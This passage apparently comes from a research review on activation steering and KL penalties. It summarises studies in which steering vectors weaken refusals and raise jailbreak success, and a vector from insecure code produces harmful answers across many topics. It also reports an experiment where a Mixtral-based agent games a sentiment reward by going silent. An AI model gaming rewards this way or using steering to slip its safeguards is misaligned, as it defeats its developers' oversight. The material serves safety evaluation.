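Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. It also assumes that the reward is flawed, so that a nearly perfect score is a sign of bad behaviour. The proof runs as follows:

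1. For every program that predicts the people's actions, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour.
2. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, to describe the event and the reward among other things, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.
3. Until the event occurs, both programs predict equally well, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
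4. When the event occurs, an agent can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour at a total KL of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the agent would need about 14 nats of KL divergence, whether it then acted for a minute or for years. More training data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extremely slowly.

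No real model is such an imitator, so they also ran an experiment. An agent based on the Mixtral language model played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. They capped the agent's total KL at 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used up much of the KL, but continuing it added little because Mixtral assigns a high probability to silence after silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the unmodified model's transcripts to this agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

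The cap of 20 nats is only 0.08 nats per token. Longer episodes with the same cap had a lower KL divergence per token, but the agent was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence. Their evidence comes from three runs with the larger cap and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also say that the experiment supports only part of the theory, since the agent learned a simple behaviour, as the theorem predicts, but optimality was not the reason for its simplicity.

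One proposed remedy is a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of people's behaviour gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a model that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator.

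The theorem does not apply directly to KTS, because KTS training has no reward, the steering vector does not respond to new events, and the reference is the original model itself. Methods that use a reward to search for vectors are much closer to the theorem's setting. MISVO's answers had an average KL of 47.5 nats on text from the original model, more than twice the larger cap in the Mixtral experiment, although the tasks and the ways of measuring KL differ. The fact that silence adds little KL may matter for ordinary steering too. Once a steered model has fallen into a loop of repeated words, the original model may well predict more of the same when given that loop. If so, the reverse KL would penalise the start of a loop heavily and the rest of it hardly at all.

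### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes the weakness to the reward, without assuming anything about how the reference model was made. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

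With a heavy tail, a model can reach an enormous average reward at almost no KL, by producing a few responses with extreme scores. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, or e^−t, which is a light one. A second model raises the share of responses above t to 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, at the following reverse KL:

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
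|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL shrinks towards zero while the reward stays high. If the true value V has a light tail, its average must return to the original model's level as the KL vanishes. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses become no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is a failure to improve on the original model.

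The result reverses if the true value V and the error X are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and an unbiased error is not enough. In one counterexample, only responses of ordinary value have any error, so the highest measured rewards come from positive errors on those responses, and selecting for them does not raise the true value.

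Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The rewards that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, which means a light tail. A search for extreme inputs found higher rewards, but on text so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

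Kwa and colleagues' theorems show only that bad solutions with a low KL divergence exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow. Earlier experiments found that true quality falls when a model optimises a reward for too long. Independent light-tailed errors in the reward would not cause this, so they suspect that the errors are not independent of true quality. Cohen and colleagues propose that optimisation amplifies simple behaviours to which the reference model still assigns some probability. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper tests them against each other.

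Switching to another penalty may not help. Some researchers propose comparing the situations two models reach instead of their individual actions, but Kwa and colleagues reply that KL has the same weakness when it compares situations. Cohen and colleagues find that limiting the largest change in probability, the quantity in Pinsker's inequality, works worse than limiting KL. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy.

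Heavy-tailed rewards are unlikely to be a problem for the adapters here. KTS has no reward, and the target loss in *STR* is zero at best, so no response can earn an unlimited score. MISVO's programming reward, the share of tests passed, also has a maximum. Only its preference task used a learned reward model, and the tests on Starling give no particular reason to expect a heavy tail there.

Part of the argument applies even without a reward, if the values in the table are read as amounts of harm. Suppose the harm from the original model's responses has a heavy tail, because a very few of them could do enormous damage. A KL divergence of 0.0024 nats would then allow one response in 10,000 to cause harm above 100,000 on the same scale, and no KL limit above zero would bound the average harm. MT-Bench grades and attack success rates have fixed maximums, so neither would reveal such a tail.

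## Which unintended changes does steering cause, and would a KL penalty catch them?

Steering towards a harmless goal, such as answering in a fixed format, can make a model fulfil more harmful requests without making its ordinary answers worse. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts would probably detect little of this, because the damage happens on other prompts. A penalty on the harmful requests would detect more, and the safety results of *STR* suggest it can prevent much of the damage. No published experiment appears to test a KTS adapter for any of the changes described here.

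### General ability, ordinary refusal and robustness

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three things that steering should leave alone:

- General ability covers fluent writing and accuracy on unrelated tasks.
- Control covers behaviour closely related to the target. If the target is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the related behaviour is the ordinary refusal of harmful ones.
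- Robustness is whether that related behaviour also holds on unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks.

Their main experiment tried to reduce overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The examples used to create each vector included harmful requests with refusals as the desired answer, so that steering would preserve those refusals. They also chose the steering strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones.

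For the robustness test, they combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. These are the results for the difference-of-averages vector, without and with steering:

| Model | Answers harmless requests (%) | MMLU (%) | Safe on plain harmful requests (%) | Safe on jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
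| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

None of the MMLU changes here is statistically significant. On plain harmful requests, only the drop for Llama-3.2-3B is significant. On jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only general ability and refusal of plain harmful requests would have approved the vectors for Qwen and Gemma.

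One of the five methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, which should keep steering from affecting refusal. Safety on jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

To find out why, Goyal and Daumé compared activations in one layer of Qwen. Harmful requests inside a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would therefore also affect harmful requests inside a jailbreak. Their plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

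The problem extends beyond refusals. In a second experiment, models were steered to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering did not worsen their fluency, benchmark scores or answers without a supplied text, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

### Vectors built from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer can weaken a model's safety by accident. They built two steering vectors for each of three older chat models. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with both a refusal and a helpful answer, and took the main direction that separates the two. For the format vector, they compared activations on 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. The attacker in their experiments could not see or change the vector.

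Both vectors had their intended effects. Compliance steering lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B and from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B. Format steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points. Compliance steering did not reduce answer quality on 100 ordinary instructions, as each model's win rate in a GPT-4 comparison rose. For Llama-3-8B this is partly by design, because Xiong and colleagues chose the steering strength at which its win rate roughly matched the original model's.

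Steering made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5% on 400 such requests, without any jailbreak. Even the format vector raised the rate for Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting its request succeeded against the unsteered Llama-2-7B 77% of the time, compared with 95% under compliance steering and 89% under format steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues ran them on only 50 requests, and the increase with the format vector was only two or three requests.

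The size of the measured damage depends on the classifier used to identify refusals. On harmful requests from a different benchmark, compliance steering reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to another. The format vector reduced this model's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points according to either classifier, so the harm from format steering varies a good deal between models and tests.

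The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a separate safety audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, found that difference-of-averages vectors consistently changed the success rate of jailbreaks, and affected simple templates more than other attacks.

### Where the KL divergence rises

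Xiong and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token of a fixed set of answers. They had another model, Mistral-7B, write harmful answers to the harmful requests and kept 125 that a classifier confirmed as harmful. For comparison, they used ordinary answers from Alpaca.

In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, with either vector, the curve peaks at the first few tokens, then drops quickly and levels off. The peak is especially high on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. A model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, and one that starts with "Sure" goes on to help, so steering only has to change the opening.

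Part of the format vector's peak is the effect the developer wanted, since a JSON answer begins with a bracket. But the bracket also replaces the apology that would otherwise begin a refusal, which may be how a formatting rule weakens refusals.

Where the curve is flat, the low KL means only that the two models would continue the text in similar ways, not that the rest of the answer is safe. By then the harmful text has already begun, and the original model will often continue it too, as the prefill attacks on Llama-2 showed.

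### Would a penalty on benign prompts register lost refusals?

A small calculation suggests that it would register very little. Suppose that an answer begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and that compliance steering lowers the score of "Sorry" by 4:

| Request | "Sorry" without steering (%) | "Sorry" with steering (%) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
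| Harmful | 98 | 47 | 1.38 | 0.65 |

On the harmless request, reverse KL cannot exceed −ln(0.99), or 0.01 nats, even if steering makes refusal impossible. A stronger vector would do more damage on harmful requests without raising this part of the KTS loss any further. Forward KL keeps growing as steering gets stronger, but it starts from a very small value.

KTS may still help indirectly if an adapter that weakens the vector's effect on harmless answers also weakens it on harmful requests. But the intended drop in refusals of harmless requests also changes the model's answers to benign prompts, so the KTS loss would penalise it too. The conflict is worse with the format vector, because the developer wants every ordinary answer to look different and the loss penalises that difference.

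The published rates also allow an estimate from real data. By the two-group formula in the previous section, a change in how often something happens requires a minimum KL per answer:

| Steering and prompts | Event | Rate (%) | Minimum reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance vector, Llama-3-8B, harmless requests | Refusal | 2 → 0 | 0.02 |
| Compliance vector, Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | Harmful answer | 2 → 38.5 | 0.85 |
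| Overrefusal vector, Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests | Unsafe answer | 3 → 7 | 0.02 |
| Overrefusal vector, Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | Unsafe answer | 45 → 73 | 0.16 |

The actual KL may be far higher than these minimums, and the two values of 0.02 come from differences small enough to be chance. Still, the last two rows show that a model's behaviour on plain harmful requests can stay almost the same while its resistance to jailbreaks falls sharply. A penalty computed only on plain harmful requests could miss that loss, so it would need to include jailbreak prompts to detect it reliably. Even then, the penalty could be small, because 0.16 nats spread over a 200-token answer is only 0.0008 nats per token.

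*STR* is the closest existing test of a penalty on harmful requests, but it measured safety only on plain requests. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, it tested control but not robustness.

### Harmful examples in the vector

A developer could instead try to fix the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. In this experiment on Llama-3-8B, the ASR on plain requests was 5% with the second vector, 36% with the first and 4% without steering. Under the automated attack, it was 76% with the second vector, 93% with the first and 73% without steering.

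This looks like a better result than Goyal and Daumé got from a similar idea, but the new vector may do little harm only because it has little effect. It lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. Gemma-7B, which refused 18% of the harmless requests, would have been a better test.

### Harmful answers across many subjects

A steering vector derived from a fault in one subject can also cause faults in others. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on Qwen3.5-27B with examples of insecure code. They ran the trained and original models on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the difference in activations. Then they multiplied this average by 3 and added it to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer.

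The steered model gave coherent, harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, including fraud and malware, whereas the original model almost never did. Overall, it gave such answers more often than the model trained on insecure code. Its answers contained less stray code, which would make the fault harder to notice. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips had similar effects.

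These benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether the model stops refusing. The earlier work on emergent misalignment found harmful answers to innocent questions, which is a different and more surprising fault. Cao and colleagues' main result may therefore resemble the lost refusals in *Steering Externalities*. They also cite an earlier finding that random vectors can weaken refusals, so the subject of the fine-tuning may explain only part of the effect.

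As steering strength increased, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose at first, then fell because the text became incoherent. A developer who tested only a high strength would see garbled answers and might miss the more dangerous lower strengths.

A penalty on ordinary chat would have the same weakness here as with the compliance vector. A penalty on the affected subjects has better support, because Soligo and colleagues trained a steering vector with such a penalty and confined bad advice to medicine. But they used the penalty to train the vector itself. It is still unknown whether an adapter can protect a model from a vector that someone else has already built.

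### The wrong answers in a bias test

An average score can hide a side effect even on the prompts the developer is watching. Raedler, Li and colleagues' 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

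An invented example shows how this can pass for success. Suppose that a test offers a stereotypical answer, an opposite answer and an unrelated one, and that the bias score is the stereotypical share of the first two:

| | Stereotypical | Opposite | Unrelated | Bias score (%) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 56 | – |
| Intended change | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 44 | 0.025 |
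| Side effect | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.21 |

Both changes give the same bias score, but in the last row the model is almost as likely to choose the stereotype as before. The KL is about eight times as large for the side effect, so measuring it on the test prompts would show that something besides the intended change had happened. A KL penalty during training on the same prompts would discourage the side effect, but it would also discourage the intended change, though less strongly.

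Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. Training a KL-regularised adapter is also fine-tuning, so if they are right, a steering vector that acted precisely on the original model might act less precisely on the adapted one, though nobody has compared the two.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Each of these studies looked for a particular kind of damage, whereas Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured many behaviours at once. They started with a list of 67, including conciseness, thoroughness, showing initiative and refusing harmful requests. They built a difference-of-averages vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for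 Qwen2.5-7B.

For every vector, they found the range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths within that range. The prompts covered six situations, such as fixing code, comforting an angry customer and handling a request that might be harmful. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The side effect on a behaviour is the slope of its score as strength increases.

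Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths, and some in Gemma-3-4B exceeded a full point. Random vectors moved scores by about 0.007 points. Most of the variation followed a single pattern in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse, and many behaviours changed as well. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

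The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second language model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but human raters who did not know the settings matched the first model's ordering on only 4 of the 15 behaviours chosen for that check.

Side effects often run in one direction only, and those that run both ways can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* also reports asymmetric effects between refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

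A common safety check measures the angle between a new vector and the refusal vector. That angle is the same in either order, so it cannot predict these asymmetric effects. In Ong and colleagues' data, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusals. Goyal and Daumé likewise found that a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction can still weaken resistance to jailbreaks.

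### Can a developer predict them?

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model and trained two things on them. The first is a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer. The second is a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from that later activation. The forecast for the effect of vector v on the behaviour is

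predicted effect = (Wv) · r

A positive result means steering should strengthen the behaviour. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking effects: its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, while repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that a probe could recognise reliably.

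Knowing which behaviours respond to steering in general is more useful for estimating the size of an effect. This requires measuring behaviours with steering on, but a developer needs to do so only once per model.

Such a forecast could help with the main weakness of a targeted KL penalty: the developer must decide in advance what to protect. Behaviours that move easily and are forecast to move in a harmful direction would be candidates for protection. Combining the forecast with the penalty is untested.

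Ong and colleagues' prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so a KL penalty on benign chat would cover many of the side effects they found. It would probably work best on the shift between elaborate and terse answers, because that shift changes many tokens. Smaller effects could survive the penalty, since by Pinsker's inequality a median side effect of 0.2 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4 requires a KL of only about 0.01 nats per answer. The KL also combines all changes into one number, so a developer who sees it rise still has to find out which behaviour changed.

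### Tests for a KL-adapted model

The original and the adapted model each need testing with steering on and with steering off. Comparing the two models with steering off shows what the adapter itself has changed, such as the shift towards corrigibility in *STR*. Comparing them with steering on shows how much damage the adapter prevents. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever they change the steering vector, layers or strength. The same advice should apply to a newly trained adapter, which is at least as large a change.

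Tests on **prompts outside the training data** should include ordinary tasks unlike the training conversations, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. At least one attack should adapt to the steered model, because a fixed list of prompts may miss weaknesses that only steering creates. *SteeringControl* (2025) offers a broader benchmark for measuring how steering one behaviour affects others. The test sets also have to be large enough to detect small changes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 2% to 4% requires about 1,100 requests per model, if the two sets of answers are independent.

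Evaluations should report KL divergence separately for each group of prompts, because an overall average can hide a large divergence on a small group. They should also report it separately for the first few tokens and the rest.

Testing at several steering strengths can reveal harm that no longer shows in the scores once the text breaks down. The models with and without the adapter should be compared at strengths where they show the target behaviour equally strongly, rather than at the same strength k. If an adapter halves the effect of every vector, it will appear to reduce side effects at the same k, but the developer will then double k to get the wanted behaviour back and may lose the whole benefit.

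Stickland and colleagues tested KTS with refusal and sycophancy vectors not used in training, but their sycophancy results cover accuracy and answer quality, not refusals. A compliance vector, a format vector and a vector from narrow fine-tuning would be harder tests, since each has weakened refusals in an unadapted model. Ong and colleagues' procedure needs 1,920 answers per vector, or 3,840 to compare the original and adapted models, so a developer could run it on every new vector before use.
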